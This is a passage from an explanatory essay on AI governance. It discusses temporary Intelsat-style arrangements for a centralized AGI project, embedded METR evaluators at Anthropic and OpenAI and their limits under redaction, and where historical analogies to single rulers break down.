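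Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of Intelsat did for their international satellite organization. A Forethought podcast describes an "Intelsat model" that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Regular changes of leadership would also help, since failing policies usually end when power passes to someone whose reputation doesn't depend on them.

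These rules would need someone outside the project to enforce them. Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Other countries might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips. But a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would face fewer such threats, so the design that best protects members from one another may give outsiders the least influence over the project.

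As a more modest check, companies have begun to let outsiders examine internal information. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, but that outsiders can examine it and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

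*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can make them remove certain sensitive findings. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR and three other organizations. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

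METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers still have to take much more on trust than with METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

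Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. Competition can therefore make oversight less open. A monopoly would not have this reason for secrecy, but there would also be no experts at rival developers, who are best able to judge what it published.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and not truly independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its government supervisors away.

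Evaluators of this kind can criticize a decision, but cannot block it or replace the people who made it. In the example of 20 decisions, suppose evaluators notice 90 percent of the errors but the company acts on only a third of their warnings. The error rate falls from 2 to 1.4 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 33 to 25 percent. Evaluators who could make the company stop would reduce the chance of a catastrophe much further, though they would also sometimes block good decisions.

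### Where the historical analogy is weak

Some differences between past governments and a controller of advanced AI make history look too gloomy about a single controller, and others make it look too hopeful:

- A modern ruler could estimate harvests from satellite images without asking local officials, so China's famine probably exaggerates how little a well-equipped ruler would know.
- Many dictators took power by force in poor or unstable countries. Stable democracies might choose a more capable controller for an AI project, and might keep some power to dismiss that person.
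- Every dictatorship on record had foreign rivals that could help to limit or repair its mistakes, and a worldwide monopoly on AI would have none.
- China's famine ended and Soviet biology recovered. Evidence about how quickly governments reverse a policy is relevant only to AI errors that leave time for a reversal.
- Voters usually wait years to replace a government. If AI systems changed greatly within weeks, elections might come too late to correct a mistake, and so might a ruler's change of mind.
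- The evidence in favor of many centers comes mostly from local services, where harm seldom spreads. There may be only a handful of advanced AI projects, and a serious mistake by any of them could affect the whole world.
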